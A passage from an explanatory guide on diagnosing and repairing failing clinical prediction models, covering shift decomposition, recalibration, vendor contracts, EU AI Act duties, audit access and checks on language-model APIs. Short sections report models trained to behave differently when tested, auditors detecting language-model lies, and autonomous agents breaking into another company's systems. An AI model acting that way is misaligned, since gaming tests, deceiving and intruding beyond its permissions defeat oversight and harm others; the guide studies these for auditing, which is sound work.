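This gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for low-risk patients and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for high-risk ones, so the shared population is 68% low-risk and 32% high-risk. The overall error rate there is 9.76% with the vendor's error rates and 12.93% with the hospital's. The analysis then has three steps:

- from 8% to 9.76%, because the hospital has more of the difficult patients that the vendor also had;
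- from 9.76% to 12.93%, because the model is wrong more often about the same kinds of patients;
- from 12.93% to 17.5%, because the hospital has many patients of a kind that was rare in the vendor's data.

The outcome shift therefore accounts for 3.17 points and the change in case mix for 6.33. Cai and colleagues warn that the line between the two case-mix steps is somewhat arbitrary, but the size of each step can still suggest a remedy. If the first step is large, retraining on the vendor's existing data with new weights may be enough. If the last step is large, someone has to collect data on the kinds of patients missing from the vendor's data.

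Real records have dozens of features, so nobody can list every kind of patient. The analyst instead trains a second model to estimate the probability that a record came from the hospital rather than the vendor. If the two sets are the same size, each vendor record is weighted by that probability, and each hospital record by the probability that it came from the vendor. These weights never exceed 1, so a few unusual patients can't dominate the result as they can in ordinary reweighting.

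The other solution is to average over the possible orders, using the *Shapley value* from game theory. It divides a joint result among players by giving each one the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join. Here the players are the changes. The case-mix shift gets (4.5 + 7.5) / 2 = 6 points, and the outcome shift gets 3.5.

| Calculation | Case-mix shift | Outcome shift | Share of high-risk patients behind the outcome figure |
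|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 4.5 points | 5.0 points | 50% |
| Error rates first | 7.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Shapley average | 6.0 | 3.5 | 35% |
| Shared population | 6.3 | 3.2 | 32% |

The rows differ only because they assume different numbers of high-risk patients, as the last column shows. In every row, the model's error rate among those patients rises by the same 10 points. No row is the correct answer to a general question about blame, but the first is the most useful for choosing a repair, because any repair will have to work for the hospital's own patients. If it brought the error rate in the high-risk group back to 20%, the overall rate would fall by 5 points.

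Sampling error can easily exceed the differences between methods. With 200 high-risk patients from each side, the 10-point rise has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

### Finding the variable behind the shift

"Case-mix shift" is still too vague to act on because it doesn't identify which patients or fields have changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley averaging to divide the rise in error among individual variables. The user first draws a causal diagram, such as one in which age affects vital signs and both affect the risk of death. The method then treats a change in each variable, given the ones that influence it, as a separate possible cause. It needs the diagram because the explanation for a rise in error can depend on which variables influence which, and the data alone generally can't show this.

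Researchers tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the Midwest and applied to four in the South. To create a known cause of failure, they removed many of the older patients from the Midwestern data. The model's error, measured by the Brier score, rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the 250 available Southern patients did less well.

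The test confirms that the method can detect a planted cause, but it can't confirm the 29.5% figure because nobody knows the true share.

Few hospitals could draw a convincing causal diagram for 66 inputs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't need one. It first splits the loss of accuracy into a part due to the patients' features and a part due to the outcomes, as in the example above. Then, for each part, it estimates how well a change in one variable alone would reproduce the pattern of losses across different kinds of patients. It also gives confidence intervals, which are important when one side has few labelled cases.

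They applied it to a readmission model at a large safety-net hospital, one that treats many patients who cannot pay. The model was trained on the general patient population, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% when they used it for patients with heart failure. Each group had 3,750 records, with 4 demographic variables and 16 diagnoses. Most of the loss came from the difference in case mix. Comparing averages between the groups did not reveal the reason, because nearly every variable differed significantly.

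The detailed analysis identified two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The intervals were too wide to show which diagnosis mattered more.

The same method can also point to outcome shift. A model that predicted whether people had public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same characteristics had different coverage in the two states. Income was the most important variable.

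When the analysis picks out a variable, a person still has to work out why it changed. If a diagnosis has become more common because more patients have the disease, retraining may help. If clinicians have only started to record it more often, it may be better to standardize how they record it. The data look the same in both cases, and the quickest way to tell which has happened is usually to ask the staff who enter the codes.

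### When a fault and new patients arrive together

A hospital might lose half of its lactate results in the same month that it opens a cancer ward. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes a way to estimate what each change does to performance before current outcomes are known. For this hospital, the steps would be:

1. Take the labelled records from the silent trial and delete the lactate results from a random half of them.
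2. Give the cancer patients more weight, so that the old records have the current mix of patients.
3. Run the model on the altered records and compare its scores with the old labels.
4. Restore the lactate results, keep the weights, and run the model again.

If sensitivity is 48% in the third step and 58% in the fourth, restoring the feed should raise sensitivity by about 10 percentage points for the current patients. The weights have to come from features the fault has not affected, or the missing results would be mistaken for a change in the patients.

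The paper tested this on twelve public datasets with deliberately added faults. It measured performance by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number. When values went missing, the estimate was off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming nothing had changed. Estimates of the gain from a repair were off by 0.7 points. Leaving out the change in the population increased that error only slightly on these datasets, but it mattered more in a test on subscribers to a music service.

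In a simulation of twelve weeks at that service, the most visible fault was not always the most harmful. A failed link to the customer table affected many users, but repairing it would have gained little. In the final week, updating some stale activity data would have lowered F1. The method also missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. It could miss a similar change in outcome rates at a hospital.

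These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which faults they had created. The method does not cover changed labels, which is another reason to check those separately.

### What each method needs from the vendor

DISDE, Zhang and colleagues' method, and the hierarchical decomposition all need labelled patient records from both the vendor and the hospital. The records must include the model's prediction for each patient and the same features, recorded in the same way. A hospital rarely gets such records from the vendor, and even a willing vendor may not have the right to share other hospitals' data.

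A simple version of the analysis doesn't require patient records from the vendor. The worked example uses only the size of each group in the vendor's test and the model's error rate in each. A one-page table by age, department and type of admission would be enough, if the vendor also states how it defined the label and what it counted as one case. This version adjusts only for differences in the listed groups, so it will tend to attribute too much of the change in error rate to outcome shift.

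The hospital can also use its own silent trial as the baseline, without involving the vendor. This comparison can explain why the model has become worse since launch, but not why it performed worse at launch than the vendor advertised. Feng and colleagues' readmission study likewise used a single hospital's records for both sides of its comparison.

Counterfactual testing can use the hospital's own old records too, but it requires running the model on records with altered values. For a vendor's model, this requires a test system or the vendor's help. The hospital also needs logs showing which values were missing, late or converted differently.

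### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Usual repair |
|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Restore the feed and leave the model alone |
| Changed label definition | Correct the monitoring and leave the model alone |
| Vendor update | Set a new threshold, or ask for the old version back |
| Case-mix shift | Set a new threshold, or restrict use to patients for whom the model works |
| Outcome shift | Recalibrate, or refit if the model also ranks patients badly |

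Repairing the wrong thing can cause a second failure later. Suppose the hospital does not notice that lactate results are missing and corrects the low scores by raising every score, so that patients with a true risk of 7% score 7% again. When the laboratory restores the feed, the adjustment will still be in place, and those patients will score 9.7%. The O/E ratio will drop to about 0.7.

The easiest change to how a hospital uses the model is a new threshold. This suits a model that still ranks patients well but produces too many or too few alerts. For example, the mammography AI needed a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray software.

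If staff also read the scores as risks, the hospital should shift the intercept. Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 5% and the O/E ratio is 1.4, so the true risk is 7%. The shift on the log-odds scale is

ln(0.07 / 0.93) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = 0.36.

The hospital adds 0.36 to the log-odds of every prediction. Adding ln(1.4) = 0.34 would be slightly too little, because 1.4 is a ratio of risks and adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. The 0.36 shift raises a prediction of 40% to 49%, whereas multiplying the risk by 1.4 would give 56%.

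Real patients have different risks, which changes the size of the shift needed. If 900 patients have a predicted risk of 2% and 100 have one of 32%, the average is still 5%, but the log-odds have to shift by 0.44 to raise the predicted number of events from 50 to the observed 70. A computer finds this value by trial. The hospital should also wait for enough events, because with 70 observed and 50 expected, the O/E ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.8.

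Raising the intercept and lowering the threshold have the same effect on alerts. If the hospital wants an alert at a true risk of 10%, it can add 0.36 to the log-odds of every prediction and keep the threshold at 10%, or leave the predictions alone and lower the threshold to 7.2%. So a hospital that can't change the vendor's scores can still correct its alerts, as long as staff don't read the displayed score as the patient's actual risk.

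If high predictions are too high and low ones too low, the hospital has to correct the slope as well. Neither correction changes the order of the patients (unless the new slope is negative), so neither helps a model that can no longer separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Only a refit, which re-estimates the weight of each input, can help such a model.

### Simple and complex updates

A refit can do worse than no update, even though it seems like the most thorough repair. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared several ways to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009. They then used data from the next six years to simulate quarterly updates, testing each version on the following quarter's patients. Each quarter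 had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

| Quarterly update | Values estimated each time | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Chosen by statistical tests | 7 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A lower Brier score is better. The refit had only four deaths for each value it had to estimate, so it mostly fitted chance patterns in one quarter's data, and its predictions became far too extreme. The version that used statistical tests to decide between no update, recalibration and a refit was meant to prevent this. Over 24 quarters, the tests selected no update 12 times but a refit 5 times, and the overall results were worse than with simple recalibration.

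The refit improved with more data. When each update used the latest eight quarters instead of one, the Brier score was 0.113, the AUROC 0.602 and the slope 0.76, about as good as adjusting the intercept alone. Refitting never did better than recalibration, which hardly depended on the amount of data.

This result partly reflects the kind of change that occurred. The share of patients who died fell from 17.8% to 13.2%, which a new intercept can largely correct. If the relation between the inputs and the outcome had changed instead, a refit with enough data might have performed best. The replay also favoured every form of updating, because it used each quarter's one-year outcomes to improve predictions for the next quarter, whereas a real transplant programme would have had to wait a year for them.

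Most hospitals should still start by adjusting the intercept. The example hospital has about 100 sepsis cases a quarter, not many more than in this study, and version 2 of Epic's model has far more inputs. Any refit should therefore be done by the vendor, or with a vendor's fine-tuning tool and several years of data. After any update, the hospital should test the new version on patients whose records were not used to make it.

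### Restricting the model or switching it off

Some failures affect only certain patients. If the model works in the emergency department but not on the wards, the hospital can turn off the ward alerts and keep the others. Turning off alerts is also a sensible interim measure for types of patients missing from the vendor's data. But restricting the model can improve its performance figures without helping any patients. In the earlier example, excluding high-risk patients would cut the error rate from 17.5% to 5%, but the hospital bought the model for those patients.

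The case for switching off all alerts is clear when the net benefit is negative at every threshold staff could handle. It is also strong when the model misses dangerous cases that staff expect it to catch and nobody can find out why. The hospital should compare care with the model to the care patients would get without it, because a disappointing sepsis alert may still find cases that staff would otherwise miss.

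An urgent pause, like Michigan's in 2020, shouldn't wait for an investigation that may take weeks. The hospital can stop the alerts but keep storing the model's scores, which turns the pause into a new silent trial. At 400 sepsis cases a year, it takes about ten weeks to collect the 74 cases needed for a reasonably precise O/E ratio. The model should then have to pass the same written rule as at its first launch. If the hospital retires the model for good, it must also tell the staff, because a nurse who doesn't know the alerts have stopped may take silence to mean a patient is safe.

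### Telling the vendor and the authorities

A useful report to the vendor includes the date of the change, the model's version, the counts of right and wrong alerts and how the hospital defined them, and the causes the hospital has already ruled out. A vendor can easily dismiss a complaint that the model "seems worse". The vendor can find out whether other customers have the same problem, which a single hospital often can't.

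Whether the vendor has to do anything about it depends largely on the contract. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, advise hospitals to treat the purchase as the main checkpoint. They recommend a written agreement on who monitors and reports what, and a duty to give notice of updates. For products built on another company's general-purpose model, the hospital should also demand that company's technical documentation and agree on how it will learn about changes. Otherwise, the other company could retrain its model and change the product's behaviour without any action by the vendor or the hospital. (Their framework is a legal analysis with invented examples, and nobody has tested it in practice.)

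The methods in this section suggest further contract terms that would give the hospital a version number with every score, the vendor's own test results broken down by patient group, the right to store scores and inputs, a test system for running altered records, and a way to return to the previous version of the model. These terms are much easier to get before signing.

In the European Union, the AI Act will give hospitals their own duties when they use a system it classes as high-risk, which includes many AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must inform the vendor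 immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to death or serious damage to health, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 26 gives no figure for how much worse a model has to become before it presents a risk, so a hospital would benefit from setting its own. Deployers also have to keep the system's automatic logs, where they control them, for at least six months, which is too short for much of the monitoring described here. For example, comparing results with the same month last year requires keeping logs for at least a year.

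These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes prioritizing emergency calls. It also exempts systems if the vendor first sold that type and model before those dates, unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a copy of an exempt system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. If a system is intended for public authorities, its vendor and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030, even if it would otherwise be exempt. The regulation also allows the Commission to relax some of the vendors' duties where medical device law already gives equal protection, but not the duties under Article 26.

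European hospitals should be careful about retraining a model themselves. Khan and Saeed write that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. In their reading, retraining that alters clinically relevant performance is a substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check before a product goes on sale. The law leaves unclear exactly which changes count as substantial, so a hospital should get legal advice before doing more than adjusting a threshold that the vendor lets customers set.

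The United States has no single law of this kind. The FDA allows the maker of an AI device to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. A hospital can ask for this plan to learn which updates to expect, but Khan and Saeed cite a study finding that few of the machine-learning devices authorized in 2024 had one. Federal rules have long required hospitals to report to the manufacturer any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and to report deaths to the FDA as well. Those rules do not cover a prediction model that does not count as a medical device. ONC's fact-sheet requirement is also ending, so a hospital that uses such a model has to rely mainly on its contract for information about updates and known faults.

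## What scores and outcomes alone can and cannot show

If a hospital's contract doesn't give it version numbers, stored inputs or a test system, the hospital can still record each patient's score and what later happened to that patient. This is called outcome-only access. If every outcome is recorded, the hospital can measure how well the model works, but it can't find out from these records alone why the model goes wrong.

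### What the list is enough for

Suppose the list covers 10,000 stays, all the labels are right, and staff never saw the scores. Suppose also that the model gives only three different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Stays | Sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,000 | 160 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 160 |
| 40% | 400 | 160 |

Each group has as many cases as the model predicted, so the scores are well calibrated. At a threshold of 10%, the model flags 2,000 stays and catches 320 of 480 cases, for a PPV of 16% and a sensitivity of 67%. Raising the threshold to 40% increases PPV to 40% and lowers sensitivity to 33%. The AUROC is 0.77. The hospital can also use the table to calculate the calibration slope, the net benefit and the workload at any threshold. In practice, it may have to estimate some of the counts from a sample, and alerts may have changed some outcomes, but seeing the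 model's code would solve neither problem.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) supports this with an experiment that trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the information each one had. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internal numbers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. The audited models were tiny and artificial, but the reason applies generally. A gap between average outputs depends only on the outputs, and PPV and calibration depend only on outputs and outcomes.

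### Why the same list fits many causes

Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 patients a 5% risk of sepsis, and 70 of them develop it instead of the expected 50. At least four events could have caused this.

| What happened | Score before | Score now | Recorded sepsis rate before | Recorded sepsis rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate results stopped reaching the model | 7% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| The vendor's update lowered the scores | 7% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
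| A resistant infection spread | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Doctors ordered more cultures, so more patients met the definition | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |

Someone with outcome-only access knows how many patients got each score and how many of them had the event. Those numbers are the same in all four cases, so any analysis of them that names one cause will be wrong in the other three. More data would not help, because 7,000 of 100,000 patients would have the event whatever the cause.

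Comparing the list with last month's helps, because the lost lactate results and the update lowered the scores, while the infection and the extra cultures did not. But the comparison can't show which event in either pair occurred, and an influx of healthier patients would also have lowered the scores. A hospital that knows of an outbreak nearby will rightly suspect the infection, but it can't learn of the outbreak from the list.

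Two models can give the same patients the same scores even if one uses blood results and the other uses only doctors' orders. A hospital could not tell them apart from scores and outcomes alone, but their scores could differ greatly if doctors changed how they order tests.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

A list of scores and outcomes can also look perfect when the scores are wrong. Suppose 100 patients all score 20%, and 20 of them develop sepsis. The score was too low for the half who came from nursing homes, whose true risk was 30%, and too high for the half who came from their own homes, whose true risk was 10%.

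| | Patients | Expected cases | Observed cases | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a nursing home | 50 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| From their own home | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 25%, none of these patients sets off an alert, although the 50 from nursing homes should. The hospital can't see this from the list until someone adds where each patient came from, because the list would look the same if all 100 patients had a true risk of 20%.

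A hospital can add such details from its own charts, but it should not trust the first gap it finds. If it splits these 100 patients in half by each of 40 characteristics that are unrelated to one another and to risk, the chance that at least one split will show a gap this large is about 60%. It should recheck any suspicious subgroup in new patients.

Mount Sinai in New York found such a subgroup using MedLog, a standard for recording every use of a medical AI model. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mount Sinai logged 2.9 million predictions from Epic's model of missed appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. At other times of day, it predicted too many absences. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error of 26.8 percentage points moved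 the overall average by about 0.02 points. The mix of departments may explain the error, since the log showed that women's health accounted for 42% of evening appointments but only 6% of the rest.

The relevant subgroup may also be the images from one type of device. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three device types had its own threshold. Setting those thresholds required knowing which type of device took each image.

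### Failures too rare to have appeared

If reviewers find no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 / *n*.

For 3,000 cases, that is 0.1%, so a hospital with 10,000 stays a year could still have up to ten such failures a year. The table shows how likely a failure is to appear in the review.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one in 3,000 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
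|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 |

A hospital can find a failure by reviewing far fewer charts if someone already suspects which patients the model fails for. Suppose one patient in 500 has a mechanical heart pump, and the model fails for a fifth of these patients. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, the hospital would need to review about 7,500 randomly chosen charts, but only 14 charts of patients with pumps.

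The calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble the reviewed ones. At Mount Sinai, the AUROC of the appointments model fell by up to 0.084 during heat waves, storms and floods. Reviewing cases from calm weeks would not have revealed this drop, no matter how many were reviewed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models, which have too many possible inputs for sampling to cover efficiently.

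### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may also react to signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can do this, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a group of models that all pass those tests but may behave differently everywhere else. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to follow the rules on prompts openly labeled as tests. The model behaved differently on prompts that only implied they were tests.

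The proof holds even if nobody intends to deceive. Toronto's kidney model worked on JPEG files in development but failed on PNG files in the silent trial, and nobody had planned that. A vendor's demonstration system could likewise differ from the live one without anyone noticing.

Outcomes from routine care let a hospital test the model on inputs that contain no sign of a test, provided the hospital chooses which cases to review only after the model has scored them. The results still cover only the conditions that have occurred so far.

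### What each further degree of access adds

| Additional access | What it helps to find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | Whether the model got the right values, and for which patients it errs | What it would have done with other values |
| Repeated queries | Which values change the score | The effect of inputs nobody tries |
| Version log | Whether the vendor changed the model on a given date | What the change did |
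| Internals and training data | How the model calculates a score, and from which patients it learned | Changes at the hospital, such as new testing habits |

An intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, used MedLog with its early-warning model. Using the recorded inputs, Noori and colleagues found that among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. Scores and outcomes alone would have shown only that some low-scoring patients deteriorated. The model appears to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried, so a nurse could mistake a low score caused by old data for a sign of recovery. The model's developers had looked for this effect and found it minor, but they had excluded periods when lactate or blood pressure measurements were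 missing.

For imaging, file headers can be part of the record. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* used them to compare 498 machines across the UK and found differences in image processing, dose and software version. It did not measure whether these differences affect AI.

The evidence from Bern is still observational, and patients whom doctors rarely test may differ in other ways. The hospital could settle whether the age of a lactate result itself affects the model's output by submitting the same patient's data twice, changing only that age.

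A single change to a chart is often not enough to show what a model is responding to. Suppose adding a lactate of 4 to a chart without one raises the score. The model may be responding to the high value or to somebody having ordered the test. Adding a normal value of 1 instead would help show which. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about systems that measure speed in videos. If a tester relabels the scale in the picture, the answer will stay the same both for a system that ignores the scale and for one that always gives the same answer. The tester needs another kind of change, such as resampling the image, to tell them apart.

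Access to a model's internals matters most when its outputs may be misleading. In another of Goyal and colleagues' tasks, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries they made. Seeing the raw scores raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and also seeing the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations) raised it by about another 0.11.

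Goyal and colleagues also trained auditors to detect lies by four language models. Using 100 replies and one hidden layer, the auditors reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached using 3,000 replies without access to the models' internals. But even with the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. So access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that auditors will detect unfamiliar failures either.

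*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial firm that starts recommending a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and the assistant's instructions but can't inspect the model. The provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. An outside regulator who sees only inputs and outputs reaches the least certain conclusion. A hospital with good logs is in the same position as the firm, but a hospital without them is worse off than the regulator. If the provider updates the model without telling anyone, that can make an incident impossible to reproduce.

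### Replaying a fixed set of cases

To detect such an update, the hospital can store a set of old cases with their scores, resubmit the cases every week, and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the software always gives the same score for the same input, any difference means that something in it has changed. With 200 stored cases, an update that changes only 2% of scores has a 98% chance of changing at least one of them. The set should include many cases near the threshold, where small changes matter most. Resubmitting cases is fairly easy for imaging, because the hospital can send old scans through again, but for a sepsis model it requires a test system.

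If the stored cases have labels, the hospital can also measure how the update changed the model's accuracy. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a tuberculosis detector on 2,708 chest X-rays from Vietnam.

| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, threshold 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
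| 3.9, threshold 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| 3.9, threshold 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

The newer version was slightly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.76. But a clinic that kept its old threshold would have sent 36% more people for laboratory tests and found 7% more tuberculosis. Most people in the test set had X-rays that a radiologist considered suspicious, so specificity would probably be higher in ordinary screening. Codlin and colleagues write that, so far, changes affecting accuracy have been discovered only because the people running screening programmes investigated. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, a study of two competing products, recommends evaluating each new version as if it were a new product.

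A count of alerts would have revealed Lunit's change within days, but it would probably have missed the change between two versions of Transpara, a breast-screening AI that scores each examination from 1 to 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 117,709 mammography examinations from Norway in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Interval cancers* are those that women discover between screenings.

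| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The share of examinations with the top score hardly changed. In a month with 1,000 examinations, a control chart would not flag a share between about 7% and 13%. The figures for interval cancers were also nearly identical, but of the 200 cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell from it, so almost a quarter changed category. A hospital can see these changes only by comparing the same cases one by one.

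The update was an improvement overall, but 11 cancers that radiologists had found at screening no longer received the top score. In three of those, both radiologists had considered the images at least moderately suspicious. The researchers could not explain the generally higher scores by the type or appearance of the tumours, according to AuntMinnieEurope. They had two versions of the model, 117,709 examinations and complete outcomes, which let them measure the change but not identify its cause.

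If old cases get the same scores when replayed, the model probably hasn't changed, but it may no longer be accurate for today's patients. The stored cases also need to pass through the live system by the normal route, because a separate test server may still be running the old version.

### Checking which language model is answering

Products that generate text can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the product has changed. The hospital has to compare how often each answer occurs.

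Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, devised a cheap test of this kind for services that resell access to language models. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because each model has its own favourites. Suppose the genuine model answered "7" in 600 of 1,000 trials, "3" in 300 and something else in 100. The service under test answers "7" in 20 of 50 trials, "3" in 25 and something else in 5. If both had the same preferences, the expected counts for the service would be 29.5, 15.5 and 5. For each count, the test calculates

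(observed − expected)² / expected

and adds up the results for the service and the reference. The total here is 9.4, which gives a *p*-value of 0.009.

To combine five such questions, the test averages tan(π × (0.5 − *p*)), which is very large for a small *p* and zero for a *p* of 0.5. If the other four questions each give 0.5, the combined *p*-value is 0.046. One revealing question can therefore be enough. In a comparison of 16 models, 250 requests led to the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models that the researchers examined in detail, at a cost of less than five cents. (A hospital that repeated the test weekly at the 5% level would still get two or three false alarms a year.)

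In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 public language model services for over four months. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. These services disclose those probabilities. The researchers sent each service the letter "x" every hour, tracked the probabilities it returned, and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

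In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes without using the probabilities. They looked for prompts to which a model gives two answers about equally often, because even a tiny change to the model will alter how often it gives each answer. In 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. A public notice confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per service per year.

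None of these tests shows what changed. Miao and colleagues found that different settings can set off an alarm even when the model is the same. A hidden instruction or an added search tool could do so too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A hospital that pays for direct access to a language model, for example to extract labels from charts, could use such a test. An AI scribe usually won't accept a request to pick a number, so the hospital could instead replay a few scripted consultations ten times each, count the omissions in the notes, and repeat this after a suspected update. The variation among the first ten notes of each consultation shows how much difference to expect by chance.

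### Whether outputs are enough for an audit

Researchers usually call query access *black-box access*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that even this is too little for outside auditors. Auditors can't try every possible input, so their results depend on which ones they think of. They also can't study a part of the system, such as a filter on its outputs, separately from the rest. And a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

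They recommend *white-box access*, which lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain it experimentally. With this access, auditors can search for failures systematically instead of guessing. They also recommend giving auditors the documentation, training data and developer's own test results, which can help them find likely weaknesses.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access. It calls this access the minimum for a useful audit and notes that it shows how the system would actually behave, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the right amount of access depends on the question.

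Vendors have reasons for secrecy, since a model's weights and design are trade secrets and its training data may contain patients' records. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary query access to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition has made companies more restrictive. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify performance than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is reasonable for a hospital that wants to know its own PPV.

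However, secrecy is a poor reason for a vendor to withhold most of what a hospital needs, because a version number, a notice of each update and a table of test results by patient group don't reveal the model's weights or patients' records.

To limit the risk when investigating deeper questions, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model, giving them access in secure rooms, and binding them by confidentiality agreements like those in other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says such access remains highly limited for the most advanced models and depends on the developer's discretion.

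An investigation can also be very narrow when the developer sets its terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A single hospital would probably struggle to get even this much access. A group of hospitals could share the cost of an assessor and would have more influence over the vendor.

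### Shared logs and pooled results

Hospitals can learn more by pooling the data they already have. If one hospital reviews 3,000 random cases, it has a 26% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If ten hospitals each do so, the chance that at least one finds it is 95%. Pooling also lets hospitals study small groups of patients and check whether scores changed everywhere on the same day.

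This only works if the hospitals record the same things. A MedLog entry has nine fields:

- a header with times and identifiers,
- the model and its version,
- the person or program that used it,
- the patient or other subject,
- the inputs,
- intermediate results, such as a language model's reasoning,
- the output,
- the outcome, and
- any feedback from users.

The version field would show the vendor's update in the earlier example, and the inputs would show the missing lactate results. The hospital would still need its own laboratory records and its label definition to tell an infection from a change in testing.

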